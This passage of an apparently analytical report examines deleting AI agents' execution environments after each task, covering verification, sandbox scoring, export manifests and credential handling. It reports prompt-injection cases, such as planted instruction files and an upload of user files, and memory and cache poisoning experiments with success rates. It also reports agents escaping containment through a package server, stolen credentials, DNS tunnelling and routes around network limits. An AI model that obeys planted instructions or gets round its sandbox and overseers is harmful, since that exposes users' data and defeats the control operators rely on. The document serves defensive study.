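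*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, would commit states not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence by any means. A teardown clause would add almost nothing to a ban on building the system.

Teardown fits these proposals best when developers have to prove compliance. IDAIS makes developers responsible for demonstrating convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines, and suggests evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have frontier developers demonstrate this to their domestic authorities. Proving that an operator deleted a particular day's machines is much easier than proving that a model can't copy itself, which is very difficult, but it establishes much less about whether the system is safe.

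### What public bodies ask for

The most detailed official guidance on agents in 2026 is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a joint document from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The American agency announced its release on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The document recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Its recommendations for designing, developing and deploying agents don't include destroying the execution environment when a task ends.

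The agencies do recommend several parts of a teardown rule. They want operators to isolate agents, to divide systems so that a failure can't spread, and to be able to return a system to a known good version. They mention sandboxes for testing agents before deployment and for limiting what an agent can do in the early stages. They also want people to be able to audit and reverse an agent's actions after a task. Returning to a good version is the closest of these to teardown, but the agencies recommend it for when someone observes unpredictable behaviour, whereas teardown by default happens whether or not anyone does.

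The agencies would prohibit agents from starting an unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains" (records of who gave which permission to whom). The expiry timers apply the idea of teardown by default to permissions instead of machines.

Further advice that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published in July mentions live monitoring, logs of actions and outcomes, and ways to interrupt or halt an agent. Halting an agent leaves its disk intact, and an investigator may need that disk. An operator who uses both emergency stops and teardown by default should decide in advance whether a stop also triggers deletion. It probably shouldn't, at least until someone has copied the evidence to a place where no agent can load it.

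The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing guidance that could eventually include teardown. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI, after an executive order of September 2026. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. When it updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the only overlay material available for download was an outline for predictive AI.

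The catalogue already has a suitable control, SI-14, on non-persistence. It calls for an organisation to start components of its choice in a known state and to terminate them at the end of a session or at regular intervals. If NIST's overlays for agents listed the execution environment as one of these components, that would come close to official support for teardown by default.

### Showing that deletion happened

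A regulator or customer can't inspect a machine that no longer exists, so an operator needs other evidence that it complied. Three kinds are available, each with a different weakness.

The simplest evidence of teardown is a deletion record from the cloud provider that identifies the machine and gives the time of deletion. An auditor can match these records with the list of tasks. Every task that ended should have a deletion record within, say, ten minutes, and any task without one needs an explanation. The provider should produce the records, because a harness that has failed to delete a machine may also fail to report it. The agent should not be able to change them, as the joint guidance recommends for logs in general.

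A deletion record proves that the provider carried out a command, but not that the command covered everything. Google's detachable disks, for example, can remain after the machine is deleted. The auditor therefore needs records for disks and snapshots as well as machines, and still has to trust the provider about backups and replicas that customers never see.

Attestation is a signed statement from a machine's hardware about the software it has loaded. It is very useful at the start of a task, because it can show that a new environment came from the approved image. It is much less useful at the end, because it cannot show that no copy of the disk remains anywhere.

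Encryption solves part of this problem. The operator encrypts each task's disk and snapshots with a key used only for that task, then destroys the key when the task ends, which makes any overlooked copy unreadable. This is a great improvement, because it is enough to confirm that one key is gone rather than every copy. Attestation can help by showing that the software handling the key was a version that never exports it. Encryption doesn't protect data that somebody copied out in readable form while the task was running.

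The third method is to look for orphans, meaning resources that no current task or approval accounts for. The joint guidance recommends a registry of agents and periodic comparison of that registry with the agents that are actually live. The same comparison works for machines:

orphans = everything that exists − everything that running tasks use − everything with a current approval.

If the operator makes this comparison every A hours, an orphan goes unnoticed for at most A hours, and for A/2 hours on average. The first term has to include disks, snapshots, keys and addresses. An audit that listed only sandboxes would find nothing wrong with Google's first set-up, even though every file would still be on the disk. The comparison also covers only accounts that the operator can list, so it could find a scheduled job in the company's own cloud account but not one that an agent created in an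 account the operator doesn't know about.

An operator can test the whole arrangement by planting something. Before an ordinary teardown, it puts a uniquely named file on the disk and starts a process that sends a signal every minute. Afterwards it checks that the signals have stopped and that no later environment contains the file. If n such tests all succeed, and they are independent and typical of real tasks, the true failure rate p is very likely below the value that solves

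(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly p = 3/n.

After 300 successful tests, the operator can be 95% confident that teardown fails in less than 1% of cases. At 10,000 tasks a day, up to 100 environments could still survive daily. Planted tests are good at finding a broken procedure, but only the comparison with the full list will find the individual machines that survived.

### Whether sandbox scores include teardown

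A customer choosing a sandbox has few published scores to check for how it handles teardown. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* is an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells agent infrastructure. It reviews the security frameworks of NIST, MITRE, RAND and others, and finds that they cover threats, organisational risk or the theft of models. The piece identifies only one scheme that scores the parts of a single sandbox separately.

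The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy appeared in March 2026 and has seven layers: machine isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, action control, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the thing to be protected doesn't exist in the sandbox). *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, its author's announcement, reports scores for 26 products and describes the first version as pending community review.

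None of the seven layers is teardown. The full scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, hosted by aliathiullah, gives some credit for similar features. A session that ends automatically at a time limit earns a strength of 2 under resource limits. A fresh operating system for each session earns a 4 under files. But a separate disk with no access to the host's files also earns a 4, and the guide doesn't require that disk to be deleted. Two products can therefore have the same scores even if one destroys its disks after an hour and the other keeps them for years.

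The guide lists persistence as one of seven threats. It defines the threat as effects that survive the destruction of the sandbox, such as a scheduled job on the host, and explicitly excludes user data that persists through disks or snapshots. This is reasonable for a scheme about escape, but it means the score doesn't cover persistence through snapshots. The guide counts persistence as fully addressed when a product scores at least 2 for isolation, files and control of actions.

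In the announcement's own example, E2B's sandbox scores 4 for isolation and 4 for files but has no control of actions, so it counts as only partly addressing persistence. Adding a policy tool called Warden brings a 2 for control of actions, and the combination counts as fully addressing persistence, even though neither product has changed what it deletes or when. The calculation also leaves out the network and credentials, which largely determine whether an agent can leave a note on a shared server.

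The taxonomy comes with a program that tests how a sandbox actually behaves, which is better than relying on documentation. But the program runs inside the sandbox, so it stops when the sandbox does and can't check what remains afterwards. The Coder executive also notes that the scheme includes no measures for after containment fails, such as a kill switch or automatic credential replacement.

An eighth layer could use the same scale of strength. A possible version is:

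| Strength | How teardown happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing deletes the environment |
| 1 | The agent has instructions to clean up after itself |
| 2 | The harness deletes the environment at the end of the task |
| 3 | The platform deletes it at a deadline, even if the harness has failed |
| 4 | Data never reach lasting storage in readable form, or the only key disappears with the task |

A tester would have to score this layer from outside, by planting files and processes and looking for them later. The tester should also score snapshots and record whether teardown is on by default, since many platforms offer both disposable and lasting environments.

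### The blanket declaration

An operator can follow the letter of the teardown rule and delete nothing by declaring everything in every environment an approved exception. This doesn't require bad faith, because a single setting can do it. An engineer who chooses Google's stateful set-up, or a persistent sandbox from Blaxel, has in effect approved keeping the whole disk for every future session.

The rule needs to limit what one approval can cover. An approval should list particular items and where they will go, and "the disk" or "the workspace" shouldn't count as an item. It should have a size limit, or an agent could pack the entire disk into one archive and list it as a single item. Anything that will run should need its own approval, separate from the data. Credentials should never qualify, because a later task can get new ones. A person has to give the approval, because the rule wouldn't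 constrain an agent that could approve its own exceptions.

It also needs limits on time. Each approval should have an end date, after which the operator deletes the item unless a named person renews it. Automatic renewal would bring the blanket declaration back. The length of the term matters more than it might seem, because it determines how many exceptions exist at once:

exceptions in force = new exceptions per day × days each one lasts.

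Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a day and approves an exception for 2% of them. If each exception lasts 30 days, 600 are in force at any time. If each lasts a year, 7,300 are, and nobody is likely to know what most of them are for. Renewals add to both numbers. But a 30-day term will also annoy the owners of useful services, who have to confirm every month that the services are still useful. Longer terms for services with an owner and shorter ones for files would be a fair compromise.

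With its definitions and limits written out, the teardown rule loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive. It runs to a page or more, while the ban is one sentence. But a company can write the rule once, before anything has gone wrong, and software can check most of it. Under the ban alone, people have to argue over the same points after every incident, when they have the agent's logs in front of them and an interest in the outcome.

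The limits can't guarantee that the approver reads each request, but the company can watch for signs that approval has become automatic. Teardown is no longer the default if the share of tasks with exceptions keeps rising or the approver never refuses a request.

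## Whether approved channels can carry unapproved state

The teardown rule lets something survive if a responsible person has declared and approved it. But an approved file or memory entry can contain instructions that the approver never noticed, and the next agent may follow them. An auditor would then find that every environment had been deleted and everything kept was on the approved list, even though one task had compromised the next.

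### How a declared channel works

A declared channel needs an export manifest, which lists what may leave the environment, and software that lets nothing else out. (OpenAI's toolkit uses "manifest" for the opposite, a list of what goes into a fresh workspace.) A short export manifest for the weekly sales report might look like this.

| Field | Report | Script | Session log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Spreadsheet, values and charts only | Python file that builds the report | Tool calls, their results, network connections |
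| Destination | Sales folder on the shared drive | Code repository, as a proposed change | Log store |
| Purpose | Monday sales meeting | Reuse next week | Investigation and audit |
| Owner | Sales manager | A named developer | Security team |
| Readers | Sales staff | Next week's agent, once the developer has reviewed it | Security staff, no agents |
| Maximum size | 5 MB | 50 KB | 200 MB |
| Expiry | 1 year | 90 days | 180 days |

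The scratch files and installed packages are not listed in the manifest, so they are deleted with the machine. The manifest does not control the storage bucket that holds the order data.

The software that enforces the manifest has to run outside the environment, under an account the agent can't use. A sound procedure would be:

1. A person approves the manifest before the task starts. The agent may propose additions but can't approve them.
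2. When the task ends, the harness stops every process in the environment.
3. An export program outside the environment reads the listed files from the disk and checks their type and size.
4. The program copies them to their destinations with its own credential, sets the readers and the expiry date, and records a checksum of each file.
5. The operator deletes everything else.

Stopping the processes first prevents the agent from changing a file between the check and the copy. Because the export program collects the files, the agent never needs permission to write to the shared drive. Docker's *17,600 Actions*, a vendor article on agent security, similarly recommends separating the authority to read from the authority to write, and controlling every path through which a write can persist.

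### Six channels and their next readers

Software can easily check a file's size and type, but it can't easily predict how the file's text will affect a model that reads it. An agent may obey a sentence that a sales manager would skip over, so the "readers" entry in the manifest matters a great deal.

| Channel | What it carries | Who or what reads it next |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable files | Documents, data, source code | People, and any agent that later works in the same folder |
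| Memory stores | Facts, preferences, notes on how to work | The model, often at the start of every session |
| Base images and snapshots | A whole disk, sometimes running processes | Every environment built from them |
| Package caches | Copies of downloaded software | Installers in later environments, including other agents' |
| Scheduled jobs | A command or a prompt, with a time | A scheduler, usually with nobody present |
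| Logs | A record of everything the agent read and did | Investigators, and harnesses that restore a session |

The riskiest channels are those that a later environment loads automatically, such as a base image, which affects every environment that starts from it. A report on a shared drive affects only the agents that open it.

Some deliverable files can also load automatically, because coding agents look for a plain text file of instructions in the folder where they work. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a malicious file of this kind that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. In Forever's tests, OpenAI's Codex followed it in more than 90% of attempts and changed its own settings. Those settings applied to every later Codex session on the computer, in any project, so deleting the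 original file would not have undone the change. A different file, written for Claude Code, succeeded about half the time.

SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that self-spreading malware exploited the configuration files of several coding assistants in May and June 2026, which gave it chances to run again. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages.

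Operators add package caches for speed and may overlook that agents can write to them. In *A disposable environment for every agent CI run*, a guide to automated software testing, the consultancy VirtusLab warns that a cache shared between runs undoes much of the isolation that disposable machines provide. OpenAI's package server acted as such a shared cache in July. In a passage quoted by Willison, the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that email, Slack or shared documents could take the place of the cache, and that independent personal agents connected in this way would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". VirtusLab calls the July incident a working worm, which is a stronger claim than Green's.

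A cache can also connect agents with different privileges. Cline, a coding assistant, used an agent to sort bug reports and gave it none of the secrets needed to publish releases, but Willison describes how the build cache linked the agent's runs to more privileged ones. Somebody later compromised the Cline package. Lemmer-Webber (2026) reports in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* that the compromised version installed another agent with full access on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone detected it.

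### Approving the route without seeing the content

In each of these cases, the channel existed for a good reason. The operator or user had accepted that it would carry files, settings or packages, but had not examined each one.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with network access. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of permitted addresses included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that permission to reach an address is permission to use every function available there. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

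That fix worked because a program can compare one token with another. A memory entry is harder to check because the harmful part may be an ordinary sentence. Anthropic warns about injected instructions that reload at every start, and compares them to the footholds intruders leave on conventional systems so they can return later. If an operator approves "the agent's notes" as a channel, such instructions could persist there.

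### What the poisoning experiments measured

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that resembles a series of disposable environments with one surviving memory store. An agent works through a series of office, travel, banking or Slack tasks, starting each with an empty context plus whatever its memory system retrieves. The only attack is a malicious instruction added to one tool result in the first task. The researchers ran 155 such series on five memory systems.

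The table gives results for series that stayed within one kind of work, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. For the last column, another model refined the malicious text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Instruction stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that acted on it | Same, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
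| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

The systems usually stored the instruction but differed more in what they retrieved. In one banking run, Graphiti had kept the instruction word for word but left it out of the facts it returned to the agent.

These memories were nearly empty, which favours the attacker. Yang and colleagues also filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations before starting a series that mixed all four kinds of work. The agent acted on the instruction in at most 5% of later tasks, and with Letta it never did. But with Memora, 45% of the series still contained at least one later task in which the attack succeeded. A fuller memory makes each task safer, but an agent that performs hundreds of tasks may still come across the instruction eventually.

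*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) raises a similar doubt about an earlier attack. That attack reportedly inserted malicious records more than 95% of the time and usually succeeded in more than 70% of attempts, but largely in idealised conditions.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured three stages separately: whether a model saved a false memory after reading a malicious document, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether the model then acted on it. They used 700 pairs of documents and attacker's goals, and six models. When the goal was to change what an agent does, as opposed to how it talks, the results were:

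- Models that managed their own memory saved the false entry in 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97% (GPT-5.4) of cases.
- Later sessions on a related subject retrieved a saved entry 94–98% of the time. Sessions on an unrelated subject did so 13–18% of the time.
- Once a related session had retrieved the entry, the model acted on it 60–89% of the time.

When a separate program chose which memories to retrieve, the whole attack succeeded in 3–66% of related sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated sessions.

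Agents that repeat one job are at greater risk because a false memory is more likely to affect a task on a related subject. The sales-report agent does the same thing every Monday, so a false memory about where to send sales figures will be relevant every time. A general assistant that books a flight one day and edits an essay the next is at less risk because its tasks vary.

The source of a memory entry also matters. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found corruption rates of 55–67%. Entries from other agents or tool results did more damage than entries from the user. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found the agent Hermes substantially more vulnerable than another agent, OpenClaw. At the start of each session, Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. Text from a web page can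 therefore end up among the instructions the model has most reason to trust.

The same problem affects a semantic cache, which stores the answers to earlier requests and reuses one when a new request looks similar enough. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) tested an attack on agents that cache their tool calls this way. The attacker's request matched the intended entry 90.6% of the time. Under attack, the agents chose the right tool 8.7% of the time, down from 93.2%, and answered correctly 3.2% of the time, down from 87.0%. The cache is normally part of the operator's shared software, so destroying an agent's machine leaves it intact. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) proposes checking whether a stored answer satisfies the new request before reusing it.

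In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) compared memory with five other ways for malicious text to reach an agent. They gave every run a fresh container and planted the text in one of the six places, across 20 combinations of harness and model. Their main rate excludes inconclusive runs and safe runs in which the agent may never have met the text. On that measure, agents did something unsafe in 91.8% of runs with planted memory, the highest rate of the six, compared with 64.5% for uploaded files and 62.3% for tool services. The memory cases came from only 15 underlying tasks and used different malicious texts from the other cases, so the ranking may partly reflect the choice of cases.

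Another group of cases tested whether agents would write something harmful into lasting state, and on the same measure they did so in 72.5% of runs. Zhou and colleagues deleted that state after each run, so they measured how agents respond to contaminated memory and how readily agents contaminate it, but not how often contamination written in one run affects the next. Multiplying the two rates would not give that frequency, because they come from different cases.

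### How far a carried compromise spreads

The exposure formula for disposable machines assumed that every environment starts clean. Suppose instead that an environment that ends compromised passes the compromise to the next one with probability p. Let q be the probability that an environment that starts clean becomes compromised during its life, and let x be the share of environments that start compromised.

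An environment ends compromised if it started that way, or if it started clean and something went wrong. The probability is

x + (1 − x)q.

A fraction p of these compromises reaches the next environment. In the long run x stays constant, so

x = p[x + (1 − x)q],

which gives

x = pq / (1 − p + pq).

In the earlier example of a two-hour machine with an average of one compromise per hundred hours, q is about 0.02. Ignoring fresh compromises, a single compromise affects an average of p/(1 − p) later environments.

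| Probability of carry-over, p | Share of environments that start compromised | Later environments affected by one compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 2% | 1 |
| 0.9 | about 15% | 9 |
| 0.99 | about 66% | 99 |

At p = 0.9, these two-hour machines spend about 16% of their time compromised, compared with 1% if every restart is clean. Although they are rebuilt twelve times a day, they are as exposed as a machine that restarts cleanly every 36 hours.

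Several weak channels can add up to a strong one. If memory, a cache and a notes file each carry a compromise with probability 0.3, independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.7³ = 66%,

and the share of environments that start compromised rises from under 1% to nearly 4%. Closing one channel therefore helps less than an operator might hope if others stay open.

The formula describes a chain in which each environment can pass a compromise to only one successor, but a shared cache can pass it to many. If ten later environments read the cache and each picks up the compromise with probability 0.2, one compromise produces two more on average, and the number grows exponentially. Green has this kind of worm in mind.

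Memory stores also depart from the formula because a poisoned entry that one session fails to retrieve is still there for the next, whereas in the formula a compromise that misses one environment is gone. If nobody cleans the store, a poisoned entry will eventually get in, and from then on the retrieval rate is a better guide than the formula. Yang and colleagues found retrieval rates of 33–90% in nearly empty memories and 5–44% in well-filled ones. These are upper estimates of the harm, since an agent may retrieve an instruction without obeying it.

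### Whether people can review what leaves

A person could in principle read every item before it leaves the environment, but Anthropic observed that users paid less attention as they reviewed Claude Code's permission prompts. That is stronger evidence against relying on human review than the figure usually cited, which is that users accepted about 93% of the prompts. The figure alone is weak evidence because most requests from a coding agent deserve approval, so a careful reviewer who rejected every dangerous request might also accept 93%.

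Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may have shifted their attention to where it is more useful. People who review exports can't interrupt the agent, because it has already finished, and the next reader of the export may start days later.

Reviewing every exported item can also take too much time. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a day, with three exported items per task and 30 seconds per item, needs 25 hours of review every day. It can avoid most of this work by approving one manifest for each kind of task and letting software enforce it. If 2% of tasks need to export something outside their manifest, reviewers have 20 requests a day. At ten minutes each, these take a little over three hours, which one person can manage without losing focus.

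Even an attentive reviewer may miss a bad item. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories work best when they resemble useful background, such as a user's preference or a requirement of the job. According to Yang and colleagues, *MemPoison* shows that write-time filters that check records individually let through those that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together.

An agent can also produce a good deliverable during an unsafe run. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, agents completed the assigned task in 97% of the unsafe runs. In 818 of the 4,461 unsafe runs, the researchers' software found no evidence of the problem in what the agent delivered. A sales manager who received a correct report from one of those runs would have no reason to suspect that it was unsafe.

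Human review is therefore best kept for items that a later agent or machine will load automatically, such as scripts, memory entries and changes to images. The reviewer should see what has changed since the last approved version and know which agents will read the item.

### Labels, scans, expiry and read-only images

Operators can also label each piece of text with its source, so that the model treats a web page differently from its user's words. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a version in which the harness wraps outside documents in markers and tells the model not to form memories from them. For goals that change how an assistant talks, the results varied widely by model. The rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false memories fell from 99.8% to 4.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none, but GPT-5.4 still saved them 69.6% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 78.8%.

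Labels can also get lost when memory systems summarise what they store, as many do. A summary may drop the note that a claim came from a stranger's email. Anthropic describes a related risk with sub-agents. If the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than raw web text because the report came from inside the system, any attacker's words in the report gain authority. The harness could instead mark everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. That is safe, but most agents read outside text constantly, so nearly everything they write would be marked.

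Content can be harmful even when its source is correctly labeled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by Ox Security, a security vendor, of 542,207 open-source components. Ox argues that companies need to know what instructions a tool can give an agent as well as who published it. It found that 82%, presumably of the components it had flagged, were malicious in the first version it observed, so comparing them with earlier versions would not have exposed them.

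Scanning checks the content itself. Anthropic expects classifiers that examine an agent's saved state at start-up to become more common. It also prefers to inspect tool results before the model sees them, because afterwards the log may show only a successful, authorised request. In laboratory tests, the best document scanner that Pulipaka and colleagues tried scored above 0.96 at locating the planted text.

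In the carry-over formula, the benefit of scanning depends on whether the scanner keeps missing the same attacks. Suppose p is 0.9 without scanning and a scanner catches 83% of compromises (the rate at which Anthropic's classifier catches overeager commands, used here only as an example). If every scan is an independent attempt, p falls to about 0.15 and only 0.4% of environments start compromised. But a scanner that misses an instruction once will probably miss it again. If it always misses the same 17% of compromises, those keep a p of 0.9, and about 3% of environments start compromised. That is still much lower than the 15% without scanning, but an attacker who can test against the scanner will use the compromises it misses.

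Expiry helps even if no one recognises the problem. If the operator empties all channels that carry state after every five environments, the average share of environments that start compromised falls from 15% to about 3% at p = 0.9. Emptying them after every ten lowers it to about 6%. Emptying the channels also deletes useful notes, so the agent has to relearn what they contained.

Giving each memory entry its own expiry date is gentler but much weaker, because an agent that retrieves a poisoned entry and acts on it may record what it did, which copies the poison into a new entry with a new date. Yang and colleagues found that, of the later tasks that retrieved the original version of the malicious text, 18–40% retrieved at least one copy made after the first task, with or without the initial entry. For the refined version, the range was 37–63%. A new entry should therefore inherit the earliest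 expiry date of anything the agent had retrieved when it wrote the entry. A person could renew an entry after reading it.

Read-only images and caches offer the strongest protection. VirtusLab recommends that a separate, trusted job fill any cache shared between runs, and that agents be unable to write to it. The alternative is to give each run its own cache and delete it when the run ends. Either way, nothing the agent has read or done can carry over through the cache as long as the restriction holds. The agent's discoveries also can't enter a read-only image unless a person adds them.

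The trusted job can still bring in a bad package from outside. VirtusLab suggests fetching packages through a proxy that allows only listed packages and rejects very new versions. This waiting period helps only if somebody discovers the problem before it ends. The malicious package in the Downloads case belonged to a campaign that went unnoticed for about two years, according to Help Net Security. VirtusLab also warns that images can contain passwords left over from the build, and that every environment made from such an image inherits them.

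Images and package caches can nearly always be read-only to agents. Memory is meant for agents to write to, so it needs labels, scans and inherited expiry together. An operator who can't provide all three may do better to let the agent propose notes that a person adds to a read-only file, especially for a weekly job.

### Why logs have to leave

Logs should be compulsory, unlike the other channels in a manifest, because teardown destroys the evidence of what happened. If the sales agent's successor starts sending figures to a strange address, investigators will want to know what the first agent read and saved, but they will have no machine left to examine.

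Isolation makes this worse while the machine is still running. Companies commonly install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork's work inside a virtual machine, customers' security teams found that their software treated the virtual machine as a single process and could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

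The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues shows that a missing record can make a run impossible to judge reliably. Before each teardown, they exported files, traces and records from the services the agent had used. They still could not reach a reliable verdict on 128 of their 6,560 runs (under 2%), and in 97 of those the export of the workspace had failed. The experiment was designed around collecting evidence, so the share would probably be higher at an ordinary company.

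The harness or the host should continuously send log entries to storage the agent can't reach, so that a crash destroys only the last few seconds of logs. If the final export fails, the operator should cut the environment's network access and keep the environment until someone has recovered the evidence or a short deadline has passed. This is a reasonable exception to deleting environments promptly, because a failed export may be a sign of trouble.

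The log also has to record which memory entries, images and cached packages each environment loaded, and what it wrote back, so that an operator can trace a compromise carried from one environment to another. Yang and colleagues could follow malicious text through a series of tasks because they compared the memory before and after the session in which they planted it. An operator who keeps the same comparison for every session can find and remove everything that descends from a bad entry. Without these comparisons, the only safe remedy is to erase the whole store.

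A log contains everything the agent read, including any malicious instructions, and a harness that restores a crashed session from its log will feed those instructions back to the model. People can also spread such instructions. After the phishing exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's credentials, researchers posted the prompt that had worked in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it. Somebody then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the researchers added a unique marker to the thread that would help them notice if an agent picked it up.

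## Whether effects on external systems can be made to expire

Deleting the machine that produced the weekly sales report doesn't delete the storage bucket, cancel the credential or recall the email. An operator who wants these to end with the task has to handle each one in the system where it exists. Some remedies prevent outside changes, while others limit how long a change lasts, reverse it, or only record it. Stronger remedies generally prevent more of the useful work an agent could do.

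### No network access

If an environment has no egress and its isolation holds, the agent's commands can't change anything outside it, so there are no external effects that need to expire. The harness copies the input files onto the disk before the task starts, and an export program collects the declared files when the task ends.

The sales report could be produced this way. The harness could fetch the week's orders from the database beforehand, the image could include the spreadsheet and charting packages, and the export program could put the report on the shared drive. The agent would then have no reason to create a bucket. The harness could also send the email from a fixed template.

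The drawback of working offline is that the agent can't get anything the operator failed to anticipate. It can't install a missing package, look up an error message or query the database again when a figure looks wrong. It may also look for a way out of the environment, as an OpenAI agent did in May 2026 when it couldn't reach documents its task required. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. An offline task should therefore come with everything the agent needs, or with an acceptable way for it to report that it can't finish.

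It is also easy to leave a gap when cutting off the environment's network. If the harness gives the agent a mail tool, messages can still go out because they leave from the harness's machine. Another gap is the domain name system (DNS), which a computer asks for a website's address before contacting it. That request can end up at a server run by the domain's owner, so the name can carry a short message out and the answer can carry one back. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mentions that an OpenAI agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot in September, after which OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model.

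### A list of permitted destinations

Most agents need some network access, so operators usually allow traffic to a list of approved addresses. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats egress controls as mandatory. Its closest item to teardown, managing the sandbox's life cycle so that code and secrets don't accumulate, is only recommended. That priority makes sense because egress controls work while the agent is running, and teardown works only afterwards.

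An allowlist prevents the agent from leaving anything at most internet addresses, but the agent can still use every function of a listed service. This is how a planted file got Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic couldn't have caught the upload on those servers, because requests from Claude Cowork are indistinguishable there from any other customer's. It therefore put the new check inside the virtual machine, where software can identify which session token belongs there.

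A listed service may also have connections of its own. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that an agent which takes over a listed service gains that service's reach. OpenAI's package server could contact the public internet, so agents that exploited it could too. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, recommends four fairly ordinary precautions:

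- block functions that a program downloading packages never needs, such as administration and token renewal
- let the package server contact only the registries it serves
- raise an alert when its traffic departs from the usual short connections and small downloads
- protect any service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet

Agents that can fetch pages but not upload anything can still cause lasting effects, because a server may store the addresses they request, as OpenAI's package server did. *What Also Happened*, by thezvi, describes an investigation by the startup Parse, which found that OpenAI's models had used various tricks to get around very narrow internet access, including creating almost a million web addresses.

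Entries on the list should have end dates, because a hosted tool can change its behaviour after somebody approves it. Maintaining the list takes effort, and an agent that needs a new site has to wait for someone to add it. The wait is a minor inconvenience for a weekly report, but it could prevent most of the work in open-ended research.

### What OpenAI changed after July

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM, and at first it denied all of them outbound network access. It blocked the package server and later removed it from that environment.

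OpenAI's new design for high-risk or untrusted code has two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one for the cluster of machines it runs on. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through another service, though specific workflows may use a service that provides cached internet content. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits. This addresses a real problem, since agents with stolen credentials had created load balancers that potentially exposed some internal systems to internet traffic.

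The events of 9 July support having separate layers. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it when it tried to reach the internet. It got out only by exploiting the package server, which offered a way around those controls.

Virtual machines alone may be a weak barrier against agents that are good at hacking. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded from its experience with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features an agent can exploit. Even a display adds more. A microVM has far fewer, so this criticism probably applies less to OpenAI's new sandboxes.

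The DNS incident happened on 20 September, two months after OpenAI began these changes. OpenAI was still introducing parts of the design in late August, so the incident isn't a fair test of the finished version. It does suggest that overlooked routes remain a general problem even after one server is removed. The design also makes research less convenient, because projects outside the high-risk group now need case-by-case approval to use the cached service, including for live pages.

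### Credentials the agent never holds

Agents often need to use passwords or keys that they rarely need to see. In Deno Sandbox, a hosted product that Willison describes, the agent's environment contains a meaningless placeholder instead of the key. When a program sends a request to an approved host, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it elsewhere.

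This arrangement makes revocation much more reliable. At teardown, the operator stops the proxy from serving the task and cancels any token issued for it. The agent never had the key, so nobody has to search message boards or logs for copies it might have left there.

However, the agent can still use the proxy to do anything the key permits. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, discusses a gym agent whose authority specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition, and narrowing the authority whenever one agent delegates to another. For example, the sales agent's credential could allow it to read this week's orders and create one bucket, but not to list every bucket in the account.

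Revoking a credential also doesn't remove any access the agent has created for itself or others. If the agent used its key to open a new account or share a folder, the account and the share remain after the key is cancelled. OpenAI's package server had a worse version of this problem in July, because agents with the stolen signing key could make new tokens at any time. A task's credential should therefore never be able to issue other credentials or grant access to anyone else. It should also expire quickly, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires.

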